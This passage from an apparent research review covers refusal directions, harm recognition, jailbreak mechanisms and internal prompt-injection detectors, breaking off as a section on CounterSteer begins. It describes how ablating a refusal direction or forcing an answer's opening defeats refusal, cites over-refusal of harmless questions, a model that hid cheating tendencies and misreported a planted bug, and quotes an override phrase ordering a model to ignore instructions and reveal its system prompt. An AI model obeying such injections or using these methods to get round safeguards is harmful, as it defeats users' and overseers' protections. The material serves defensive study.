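Much of the later work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers found a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. When they removed this direction from the hidden states, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

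Removing the direction did little damage to other abilities. On three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the scores of the largest model in each family changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what models refuse. Refusal training had evidently left these models able to answer the requests they refused, but this doesn't show that they form an answer while refusing.

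One result suggests that the altered Llama-2 70B could also still recognize harm. Without a system prompt, it gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests. With its standard system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content, it did so for 4.4%. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the model could still follow that instruction. If so, it must still have recognized which requests were harmful.

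The team also examined how a nonsensical string of text can stop Qwen 1.8B from refusing a harmful request. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the string, and the refusal signal dropped to about its level for harmless requests. The result comes from one string and one small model, but it shows how an attack can prevent a refusal from forming without hiding the request.

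Later studies suggest that a single direction does not fully account for refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a replication in which removing the single direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. Refusals of harmless requests also overlapped with ordinary answers along this direction, which suggests that models have other ways to refuse.

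Refusals unrelated to harm also share this direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used 213 matched sets of four prompts to compare refusals of unsafe requests with refusals due to missing knowledge, and found that both kinds shared a dominant direction. A strong signal along it therefore suggests that the model is about to decline, but not whether the reason is safety or a lack of knowledge.

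### Recognising harm without refusing

If the refusal direction mostly reflects the decision to decline, the model may represent harm somewhere else. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this representation at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. They concentrated on mistakes, in which a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one, because these cases separate harmfulness from refusal.

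When the model accepted a harmful request, its hidden state at the end of the instruction was closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the formatting tokens, it was closer to those for harmless requests that the model had accepted. The first hidden state reflected whether the request was harmful, and the second reflected whether the model would refuse. Zhao and colleagues report that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

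Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions do different things. The team therefore asked each model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

| Request | Answer without steering | Steering with harmfulness direction | Steering with refusal direction |
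|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement both ways, which is good evidence that the model uses it to judge harm. The test is less informative about the refusal direction, because "No" is both an answer to the question and a natural way to refuse. Adding the refusal direction produced "No" even for the bomb, so it may only make the model more likely to write words of refusal, whatever its judgement. The test therefore can't show that the underlying judgement stayed the same.

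Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the internal harmfulness signal barely changed. A detector based on this signal could therefore keep working after such fine-tuning. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, their detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text.

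*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the two signals while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B generate answers to three kinds of jailbreak.

| Jailbreak | Harm signal while reading | Refusal signal while reading | Harm signal while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to play a persona | present | suppressed | strong |
| Rewords the request | suppressed | present | strong |
| Disguises the request as code | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

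A model can therefore fail to detect the harm in a request and detect it only in its own answer. Chua and colleagues think this detection comes too late to change the course of the answer.

Some of this "harm" signal may just reflect topic. The harmful prompts came from one dataset and the harmless prompts from another, so the groups differ in subject and style as well as harm. The direction for answers came from a similar contrast, so it may also reflect topic, since a model writing about explosives presumably has hidden states about explosives. The test with "Certainly" and "No" is better evidence of recognition because the steering changed a judgement.

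In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) measured the two signals with the Jacobian lens, using lists of words such as "sorry" and "cannot" for refusal and "illegal" and "harmful" for harm. They studied attacks that force the model to begin its answer with words the attacker chose. As the forced text went on, the refusal signal fell to its level for harmless requests. The harm signal also weakened, but it stayed above its level for harmless requests after the model began writing freely. Restoring the refusal signal substantially reduced the attacks' success across four open-weight models, so the signal appears to affect behaviour.

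The gap between recognition and action also appears outside jailbreaks. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes models' safety failures in less widely used languages to this gap. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studies unanswerable questions, which models often answer anyway. Across 11 models, the direction for recognising such a question had a similarity of only 0.087 to the direction for safety refusals. Training a model to refuse harmful requests evidently doesn't connect everything the model recognises to a refusal.

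A model's recognition of harmful requests can change with how it represents the user. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 13B chat 100 requests, most of them harmful but reworded to seem less so. The model responded to 39% of them, and to 52% when the team steered its hidden states away from representing the user as selfish. Steering also made its internal interpretation of the requests more charitable. In one case, the model interpreted a request for misinformation as a request for a "fictional study" meant to make readers think.

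*Silent Alarm* (2026) attempts to measure a model's recognition of danger by scoring the danger-related words that the Jacobian lens shows before the model answers. Developers can use the score to check whether compressing or modifying a model has weakened that recognition. The score is only correlational, and it misses recognition that doesn't show up as one of the words on its list.

### Warnings that appear while the model is still reading

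These studies mostly examine finished chat models, so they can't show which signals came from training. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared a post-trained model with its base version. They gave both models a message from a user whose pain was gone after taking Tylenol. The dose was either a standard 1,000 mg or a dangerous 8,000 mg.

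The team applied the Jacobian lens at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user had asked for anything. In the post-trained model, the lens's word list included "safe" and "safely" for the standard dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. In the base model, it included "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The base model went on to write a similar answer, but words related to that answer tended to appear in the list only once the assistant's turn began.

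This training therefore appears to have made the assistant's reaction start earlier. It probably didn't create the underlying knowledge, since the base model could produce a similar answer, and Dong and colleagues found readable signals of injections in base models. The base model may also have represented the danger in a form the lens doesn't show. Post-training includes much more than refusal training, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of refusal training.

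A model's internal reaction to a text doesn't guarantee that its response will change. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose between pairs of debatable outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, and was then forced to begin an answer with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared prominently on the lens's list, much more than in the base model. The model still argued for the forced option in 88% of cases, compared with only 3% when the forced opening was plainly wrong, such as a false capital city.

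Safety training can also leave an unwanted tendency partly in place. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had become more broadly misaligned after researchers deliberately led it to cheat on coding tasks. Later safety training made it behave well in chat, but not when it worked as a coding agent. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the training reduced but did not eliminate words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick". These words were almost absent in a model that had never learned to cheat.

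### Whether an answer forms behind a refusal

Ghandeharioun and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that harmful information is often still present in a model's earlier layers when its final output is safe. They let earlier layers of Llama 2 13B chat determine the first token of its answer, reasoning that safeguards act mainly in later layers. With the best single layer, the model responded to 40% of the harmful requests. The figure rose to 55% when they counted a request as successful if any of the later layers they tested produced a response.

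The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The model responded to 39% of the requests without any intervention, so intervening at the best single layer added almost nothing. The 55% figure counts requests that got a response in at least one of 13 attempts. A response also counted if it only showed willingness to answer, and human raters agreed only moderately on which responses were harmful.

The intervention changed only the first token. The model then wrote the rest as usual, continuing from an opening it wouldn't otherwise have chosen, and the harmful content could have formed at that stage. The experiment shows that a refusal can depend on how the answer starts, but it doesn't show that the model already had a finished answer when it refused.

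Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested whether information that a model refuses to give can still be read from its hidden states. They used jailbreaks to get three small chat models to state numbers they would normally withhold, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. They then trained linear probes to predict these answers, whether or not they were true, from the hidden states for a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the occupation or country.

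On Gemma 2 9B, many of the probes' predictions correlated with the model's answers at about 0.7, and some at above 0.9. The probes performed worse on the two smaller models, and worse for political figures and invented names than for countries and occupations. Some probes trained on a base model also worked on its chat version, which suggests that chat training left those representations largely unchanged.

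The researchers then asked the chat models to compare pairs, such as which of two occupations had a higher average IQ, and built a ranking from the answers. For two occupational attributes on Gemma 2 9B, the probes' predictions correlated with this ranking at above 0.7. Shrivastava and Holtzman argue that the models therefore actively use the information. That claim is a bit too strong, because they never changed the hidden states to see whether the comparisons changed, and they needed a jailbreak to get the comparisons as well. A probe might also predict the model's number for a country from something else the model represents, such as the country's wealth.

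These hidden states came from a neutral sentence that gave the model nothing to refuse. The study is good evidence that refusal training leaves some information in the model, but it doesn't show that the model forms the answer while refusing. A single number is also much easier to read from a hidden state than a set of instructions.

### Why a trace may be harmless or useful

A model must represent a request well enough to refuse it, so a trace of harmful content inside the model isn't necessarily a failure of training. The model also needs the concepts of overdose and phishing to warn a user who took 8,000 mg of Tylenol or help someone avoid a phishing email. Internal detectors depend on these traces too. The detector that Zhao and colleagues built works because fine-tuning had left the harmfulness signal in place.

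A model's internal representation of something can even help keep it out of the answer, as the representation of France did in the Jacobian lens experiments. None of these studies included the equivalent test on a refusal.

Probes can find information that a model doesn't use. This is a particular problem for the third claim, that the model forms an answer even while refusing, because a model that has learned about a subject carries information about it whenever the subject comes up. To show that an answer had formed, researchers would have to find content specific to that answer while the model was refusing, and then show that later layers use it.

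An internal trace is worrying when a small change can make the model act on it. If altering the opening of a response is enough to produce a harmful answer, refusal training has left the ability in place with little to restrain it. The harm is much the same whether or not the answer had already formed inside the model.

### Training that targets the hidden states

Some developers have tried to change the processing itself. Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, train the model so that its hidden states for harmful content become perpendicular to the original ones. For example, a state with only two entries might change from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). Later layers then no longer receive the state they would have used to write a harmful answer. Circuit breakers aim to stop the answer from forming, whereas ordinary refusal training replaces it with an apology.

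A perpendicular state may still contain information about the topic. A new probe might even identify harmful requests more easily than before, because the training has moved their states away from everything else. Circuit breakers can therefore disrupt the model's use of harmful content without erasing all information about it.

Latent adversarial training, which Sheshadri and colleagues applied to harmful behaviour in 2024, disturbs the hidden states during training and teaches the model to behave well anyway. An attacker's text has to act through the hidden states, so training on disturbed states might prepare the model for attacks worded differently from any in its training data. The method can work without removing the harmful content, because the later layers could learn to respond safely to it.

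Chua and colleagues developed a third approach, HARC, which tries to connect recognition to refusal. It measures how strongly a hidden state points along the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction, and calls the two amounts p_harm and p_ref. For a harmful request, the loss is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the strength that both signals should reach. If m is 0.5 and a jailbreak leaves p_harm at 0.6 but p_ref at 0.1, the loss is 0.4, and training strengthens the refusal signal. For harmless requests, a separate loss pushes both signals down. The method applies the same idea to the opening tokens of the answer, to catch requests whose harm the model registers only after it has begun to write.

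The table compares HARC with several other methods on four kinds of jailbreak. Each cell gives the average attack success rate, then the share of requests the model refused on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Added training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% / 10.9% | 63.2% / 9.1% |
| Examples of refusals | 15.7% / 23.9% | 25.7% / 33.9% |
| Preference training | 6.7% / 48.8% | 32.4% / 16.5% |
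| Circuit breakers | 12.0% / 11.3% | 50.9% / 5.7% |
| Representation bending | 7.8% / 87.8% | 1.9% / 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% / 3.5% | 13.3% / 2.6% |

Circuit breakers prevented most of the attacks on Llama with almost no extra refusals. On Qwen they reduced attack success by only about a fifth, and one of the four attacks worked slightly more often than before. Preference training, which targets only outputs, stopped more attacks than circuit breakers on both models but made the models refuse more harmless questions. Representation bending, which changes hidden states as circuit breakers do, produced a Qwen model that refused every harmless question, so an attack success rate can be misleading on its own.

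The comparison somewhat favours HARC because HARC's developers ran it, and each method was trained only once. Circuit breakers may also have needed different settings on Qwen. Chua and colleagues didn't include latent adversarial training, so the table doesn't show how well that method has held up. They note that attacks spread over several turns have beaten even strong defences that act on hidden states.

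HARC can only strengthen a signal that already exists, and requests disguised as code produced almost none while the model read them. These attacks still succeeded 29.0% of the time on Llama and 34.0% on Qwen. Someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples, and Chua and colleagues suspect that HARC's narrow changes are easier to reverse than broader ones. They didn't test attackers who write their text specifically to get past HARC.

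Training on text can also change hidden states in a useful way. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short reflection on its principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They tested it without interruptions, on 27 transcripts in which an agent had planted a software bug and now had to report on its work. The average dishonesty score, where 0 is an open admission and 1 is presenting the bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared more often in the J-space. Removing words of this kind raised the score to 0.22, but removing them from the original model made no difference.

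Most of the improvement on that test therefore depended on the new internal content. In a second test, where models had a hidden instruction to deceive the user, removing such words reversed only part of the improvement. So training on outputs can change a model's internal processing, and what it changes depends on which outputs developers reward.

### How the four claims stand for injections

None of the training methods in that comparison was designed to stop an injected instruction that is harmless in itself, such as the supplier's order to forward an invoice. Meta-SecAlign's failures with delayed triggers suggest that training against injections can also leave the instruction available to the model.

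Those failures don't show that the model was carrying out the task in the meantime, since it could have gone back to the instruction when the trigger came. The closest evidence for hidden execution is that Claude worked out a sum while copying a sentence, but it was following an instruction in the prompt to do so. TaskTracker's results show only that ignored text leaves a trace in the model's activations.

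In a direct test, researchers could hide a small sum in the supplier's email, with an instruction to work it out, and use only the runs in which the model ignores the instruction in its summary. If the answer appeared in the hidden states, the model would have done at least part of the task. They would also need a control email that mentions the same sum without asking the model to solve it, since a model may do easy arithmetic automatically.

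There is strong evidence so far that models still represent a request's topic after refusal training. There is also evidence that they often recognise harm, even when they fail to refuse, though they largely fail to recognise it in some disguised requests. At least some models retain information after training that could go into a refused answer, but the experiments don't show that a model forms a full answer while refusing. No experiment has yet tested whether a model internally carries out an injected task that it appears to ignore.

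## Five internal detectors compared on the same attacks

An injection can leave a trace in a model's hidden states even when the model ignores it, and several research groups have built detectors for such traces. Their published scores are hard to compare because each group used its own attacks. In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI ran five detectors on the same attacks. They scored successful and failed attacks separately to see whether each detector responds to an attack's presence or to its effect on the model.

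The five detectors are PIShield, Attention Tracker, and one version each of the role probe, the Jacobian lens, and Dong and colleagues' exposure probe.

### PIShield and the last token

*PIShield* (Wei Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that injected text is an instruction, while most outside text is only information. The detector therefore gives a model only the document, without the user's request, and takes the last token's hidden state at one layer. A linear probe uses this hidden state to estimate the probability of an injection, and PIShield flags the document if it is above 0.5.

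To train the probe, the team used 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 texts with ordinary instructions planted in them. They fitted one probe per layer and kept the one that was most accurate on a held-out fifth of the data.

In the PIShield paper's tests, the probe wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts on average and missed 1.4% of injected ones. It missed at most 2% of attacks whose wording was optimised to evade it, but each search for such wording ran for only 100 rounds.

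PIShield failed at every layer of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no instruction training, but Dong and colleagues found that probes on base models scored about as high as those on instruction-trained models. The results may differ because their probes could use an agent's position in the conversation as a shortcut, while PIShield processes one document at a time.

### Attention Tracker and the user's task

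*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measures attention instead of hidden states, specifically the share of the last input token's attention that goes to the user's instruction. In some attention heads, that share falls sharply when the data contains an injection, because attention moves to the injected text. The researchers call this the distraction effect.

To find these heads, they used 30 random sentences, each with an instruction to say a certain word. They then added an order to ignore that instruction and say something else. For each head, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the attention on the original instruction, with and without the attack. They kept the head if

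(μ_clean − 4σ_clean) − (μ_attack + 4σ_attack) > 0

Suppose a head gives the instruction an average of 0.80 of its attention on clean sentences and 0.40 on attacked ones, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05. The result is 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, so the method keeps the head. If the second standard deviation were 0.10, the result would be −0.08 and the method would drop the head.

In Gupta and Tembey's version, each head that passes this test gets a focus score:

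focus = attention on the user's task ÷ (attention on the task + attention on the outside text)

The detector's score is 1 minus the average focus score. Suppose one head gives 0.2 of its attention to the task and 0.6 to the supplier's email with the injected line, and another gives 0.3 to each. The rest goes to tags and other tokens. The two heads' focus scores are 0.25 and 0.5, so the detector's score is 0.625. If their focus scores were 0.8 and 0.7 on a clean email, the detector's score would be 0.25.

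Hung and colleagues also found that the attack wordings with the highest success rates drew the most attention away from the instruction. Their detector might therefore respond both to whether an attack is present and to how effective it is.

### Two models and 2,000 attacks each

Gupta and Tembey gave 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls to each of two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Every prompt had a short system message followed by one user message, which contained a task and some outside text under separate labels.

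GPT-5.6-luna judged every response twice, and a further pass settled disagreements and doubtful cases. An attack counted as successful only if the response followed the injected instructions in substance. Quoting, translating or warning about the injection didn't count.

The researchers also strengthened some failed attacks by adding a sentence telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request. They replaced the originals with the strengthened versions that worked, 53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma. Each model's final set had 2,000 attacks, of which 800 succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

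None of the detectors learned from these outcomes, but four of them differed from the originals:

- PIShield read the whole prompt, including the user's task, instead of the document alone.
- The Jacobian lens fed a classifier that used how prominently "fake", "injection", four other words and a longer list of related concepts appeared. Some of its readings came from the first 20 tokens of the response.
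- The role probe measured Systemness, or resemblance to a system prompt, instead of Userness. The outside text was in a user message, not a tool result.
- The exposure probe learned from AgentDojo runs with many turns, but here it scored single prompts with no tool calls.

### Similar overall scores, opposite strengths

The table gives each detector's AUROC against the same 1,000 harmless controls.

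| Detector | Qwen, all attacks | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, all attacks | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
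| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and Attention Tracker have almost the same overall score on Qwen, but they do well on different attacks. PIShield detects most of the failed attacks but does poorly on the successful ones, while Attention Tracker does the reverse.

On both models, PIShield and the Jacobian lens did better on failed attacks, and the other three detectors did better on successful ones. The smallest difference, 0.046 for the role probe on Gemma, has a margin of error of 0.023, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. On Gemma, the lens was barely better than guessing at separating successful attacks from harmless text.

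These scores compare attacks with harmless text, so they don't directly measure how well a detector separates successful attacks from failed ones. The average scores suggest that some detectors can do this to a degree. On Qwen, Attention Tracker's average score was 0.808 for successful attacks and 0.475 for failed ones, while PIShield's was 0.594 for successful attacks and 0.856 for failed ones.

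### Recognition against influence

Gupta and Tembey interpret the split as a difference between two kinds of signal. PIShield and the lens may capture the model's recognition of an attack, which is strong when the attack is obvious and may also help the model reject it. The other three may capture the injected text's influence, since a model has to use that text to follow it. Attention Tracker measures that use most directly, because attention carries information from the outside text to the token just before the answer.

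The exposure probe doesn't fit this account very well. Like PIShield, it is a linear probe trained to detect an injection's presence from a hidden state at the end of the prompt, yet the two are better at detecting attacks with opposite outcomes. They used different layers and were trained on different injections, so the training examples may explain this difference as much as the kind of signal does. Kale and Vishwanath report similar evidence from probes that were also trained to detect presence. On four of the six models, most of the attacks these probes missed in new applications were ones the agent had ignored.

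The split could also come from the wording of the attacks rather than from two separate signals. One failed attack on Qwen orders the model to ignore all previous instructions, enter an "unrestricted expert mode" and reveal its system prompt. One that succeeded is an "internal note" in a support ticket, asking for the likely addresses of administration pages. The first is easier both for PIShield to detect and for the model to refuse. Many of the injected requests were themselves harmful, so refusal training may have stopped some of them whether or not the model recognised an injection.

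Some of the adaptations may also have biased the results. If a model begins its response by declining an injected instruction, "injection" may appear in the lens's list simply because the model is about to write it, which would make failed attacks easier to detect. Ye and colleagues found that systemness depends heavily on position, with text near the start of a prompt scoring highest. If the successful attacks tended to be in shorter documents, the role probe could score them higher for that reason alone. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that length, wording, source and type of attack may all have contributed to the results.

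The strengthened attacks are a bigger problem on Gemma than on Qwen. About 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma contain the same kind of added sentence, so a detector that responds to that sentence would seem to detect success. Only 7% of the successful attacks on Qwen contain it, and the split appears on Qwen too.

The success label marks whether the model complied, so an injection that only changed the summary would count as a failed attack. The table is therefore evidence of a link between three of the detectors and compliance, on two fairly small models and one prompt format. It doesn't show that any of them measures an injection's influence in general.

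### BASIS and its two probes

In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between an injection's presence and its success more directly by training a probe for each. Both probes use the same ratio as Attention Tracker's focus score, calculated for every head in the model. The team trained the presence probe on clean and attacked prompts, and the success probe, called the breach probe, only on attacked prompts, which they labelled by running the model and checking whether it obeyed the injection.

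The tests covered six open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four tasks: judging sentiment, translating, summarising and answering questions about a passage. The presence probe detected injected text perfectly on every model, with an AUROC of 1.000. But its scores predicted rather poorly which attacks would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe.

The two probes also relied on different heads. On Qwen3-8B, the presence probe used about 10 heads and the breach probe used 100 to 300. In a summarising test on another model, Mistral-Nemo, the presence probe's heads were mostly in early layers and the breach probe's were mostly in middle and late layers. This matches the order that Wen and colleagues found in hidden states.

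Some of the 0.953 may come from differences between the developer's prompts, since the team tried six of increasing strength. On Qwen3-8B's sentiment task, 53% of attacks succeeded against one of the weaker prompts, and none succeeded against the two strongest. If the test data mixes these prompts, a probe can score well by telling strong prompts from weak ones, without learning anything about the attack.

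The BASIS results also complicate the idea that attention reveals influence. Attention Tracker scored 1.000 for detecting the presence of an injection on all six models, even though many of the attacks had failed. In Gupta and Tembey's test, it scored only 0.691 and 0.636 on failed attacks. Attention can evidently reveal an injection that the model doesn't follow, at least when the injection is blunt and the text is short.

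### Whether to let a failed attack through

Qin and colleagues added the second probe because most detectors reject any input that contains an injection, including inputs the model would have handled correctly. In the sentiment test with the weakest prompt, 322 of 500 attacks failed on Qwen3-8B. Rejecting everything the presence probe flagged would have blocked all 322. BASIS rejects an input only if both probes flag it, so it blocked 12.4% of these failed attacks. The successful attacks it let through made up 1.6% of the 500.

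Averaged over all the models and tasks, BASIS caught 93.2% of successful attacks and rejected 18.4% of failed ones. When the team used the model's gradients to find wording that lowered the breach probe's score, BASIS caught 73.3% of successful attacks, in a test with only 50 examples.

Letting a failed attack through is reasonable if the conversation ends after one answer, but it is riskier for an agent, because the injected text stays in the context. In the tests by Szczepaniak and colleagues, an order to act once the user said "thanks" usually did nothing at first and then succeeded a turn later. A breach probe trained on immediate responses would probably let such an order through. Blocking every detected injection is therefore probably safer for an agent, even though it stops some attacks that would never have worked.

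### Unfamiliar documents

*Attention Tracker* reported that the attention heads it found with 30 random sentences work on any dataset. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026), sponsored by the security company HiddenLayer, tested this claim on agents and added a variant that gives every head its own weight. The figures are AUROCs averaged over five models.

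| Attacks | Attention Tracker, original heads | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on similar attacks | Weighted heads, trained on similar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (agent runs) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker was little better than guessing. The prompts there contain long, structured tool results, and the focus scores for clean and attacked prompts largely overlapped. In Qwen2-1.5B, the share of attention on the user's task rose under attack in about 42% of heads. Attention Tracker keeps only the heads where it falls, while the weighted version can use both kinds. But the weighted version did well only when trained on AgentDojo examples. After training on the other datasets, it scored between 0.62 and 0.65.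 The AgentDojo test had just 51 examples, so these figures are rough.

Zou and colleagues had already found that Attention Tracker, at the threshold they used, wrongly flagged 98% to 99% of clean texts in two collections of long documents.

Hidden-state probes lose accuracy on unfamiliar data too. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary text. Researchers usually train and test a probe on different examples from the same datasets. Fomin instead left one dataset at a time out of training and tested the probe on it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, and across four models the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

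The results behind these averages vary widely. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks without having trained on that dataset, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them. The Llama probe also wrongly flagged about 17% of the Enron office emails when it had not trained on them.

One cause may be that the datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier using the same kind of hidden states as the probe identified a prompt's dataset with 89% accuracy. Several of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe can label their prompts correctly by recognizing the dataset, such as Enron emails. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. Removing the directions that identify datasets made the probe worse, which suggests that some of those directions also help identify attacks.

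The probe still compared fairly well with detectors that read only text. It caught 66.7% of indirect injections from datasets it hadn't been trained on, compared with 37.3% for Prompt Guard 2. But it also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.4%. With a stricter threshold, the probe caught 53.1% of the injections and flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts.

### Attacks without orders, and orders that help

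An attack doesn't have to contain an instruction. The supplier's email could state as a routine fact that the customer's accounts department keeps copies of all invoices at a certain address. An assistant might send the invoice there to be helpful. PIShield looks for instructions, so it would have little to detect.

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on attacks against web-browsing agents, using both text and images. According to Gupta and Tembey, existing detectors did substantially worse on attacks with no explicit instruction or visible alteration. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) points out that *WAInjectBench* has no matched pages with and without an attack. A detector's score could therefore partly reflect other differences between the pages, which makes the size of that gap a little uncertain.

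Detectors make the opposite error on harmless instructions, such as a form's notes on how to fill it in. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes helpful instructions from third parties in a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks and 560 injection cases. Gupta and Tembey report that defences which look effective on fixed benchmarks can block such instructions. Zou and colleagues list the same weakness for PIShield. Its probe receives only the document, so it can't distinguish instructions that serve the user's request from those that don't.

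Gupta and Tembey's table can't show how the five detectors would handle this. The harmless controls in their printed examples are a web request and an extract from a labour law, and neither tells the reader's assistant to do anything.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose an agent reads 100,000 tool results, of which 100 contain an injection. A detector that catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 5% of clean results would raise 90 true alerts and 4,995 false ones. Fewer than 2% of its 5,085 alerts would be real. In general, if r is the share of tool results with an injection, t is the share of injections caught and f is the false-alarm rate, then

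share of alerts that are real = rt ÷ [ rt + (1 − r)f ]

Lowering the false-alarm rate raises the share of alerts that are real much more than catching the last few attacks would. If the rate fell from 5% to 0.1% and nothing else changed, there would be about 100 false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts would be real. Catching all 100 attacks at the 5% rate would only raise the share from 1.8% to 2.0%. Gupta and Tembey set no thresholds, so their scores can't be converted into numbers of alerts.

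The choice of alert threshold can matter as much as the choice of probe. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how much checking would be needed if every alert went to a slower check, such as a second language model, and 1% of tool outputs contained an attack. At the default threshold of 0.5, a standard probe in familiar applications would send 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check. Retraining the probe with matched harmless examples cut this to 74,000. At one second per check, those outputs would take about 88 hours to check with the standard probe and 21 hours with the retrained one.

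They then set the threshold so that each probe flagged 1% of normal outputs in the applications it had trained on. The two probes now needed about the same number of checks, and the retrained one caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the other. In new applications, the retrained probe caught 82% and the other 80%. A simple filter that reads only the text, trained on the same data, caught just 38% there because its threshold didn't carry over. When the threshold was set using the new application's own traffic, the filter outperformed the retrained probe, catching 87% compared with 74%.

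Sending the alerts to a person would probably not work at these volumes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, and that they paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Users would have even less reason to read injection alerts carefully if they found that 98% of them were false.

### Who can run these detectors

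All five detectors need access to a model's internal computation, which model developers have and some already use. Kale and Vishwanath write that Anthropic uses injection probes on tool outputs, citing the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. They also cite work on probes for other risks, including Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks and a study of probes for Google's Gemini models. They report that putting probes in front of larger classifiers cuts the compute needed for checking by more than a factor of ten.

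Hidden-state probes add little overhead to running a model, but Attention Tracker can add more. Efficient attention software doesn't return the full table of attention weights, so Gupta and Tembey had to use a slower method. In a test by Kawasaki and Lee on 2,048 tokens, storing the weights raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while a hidden-state classifier needed 2.2. The score uses only the last token's weights, so better software could remove most of that overhead.

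A company that can use a closed model only through its public interface can't read the model's activations. It can instead run a small open model on the same documents and read that model's activations, as PIShield allows. This works for detecting whether a document contains an injection, but it is much less suited to predicting whether the closed model will follow the injection, since the same email may work on one model and not the other.

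## CounterSteer: removing the tendency to follow injected text

*CounterSteer* (2026) describes a defence that alters the hidden states of every tool result, harmless or not, to make the model less likely to treat the text as instructions. The assistant can still read the supplier's email, but should no longer treat the line about forwarding the invoice as an order. The defence doesn't rely on a detector to decide whether each document is dangerous, so the model isn't left unprotected when a detector misses an attack.

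Like other steering experiments, CounterSteer also tests what causes a model to obey injected text, because researchers can shift the model's hidden states either way along a direction and see whether it obeys less or more.

### Finding a direction and subtracting it

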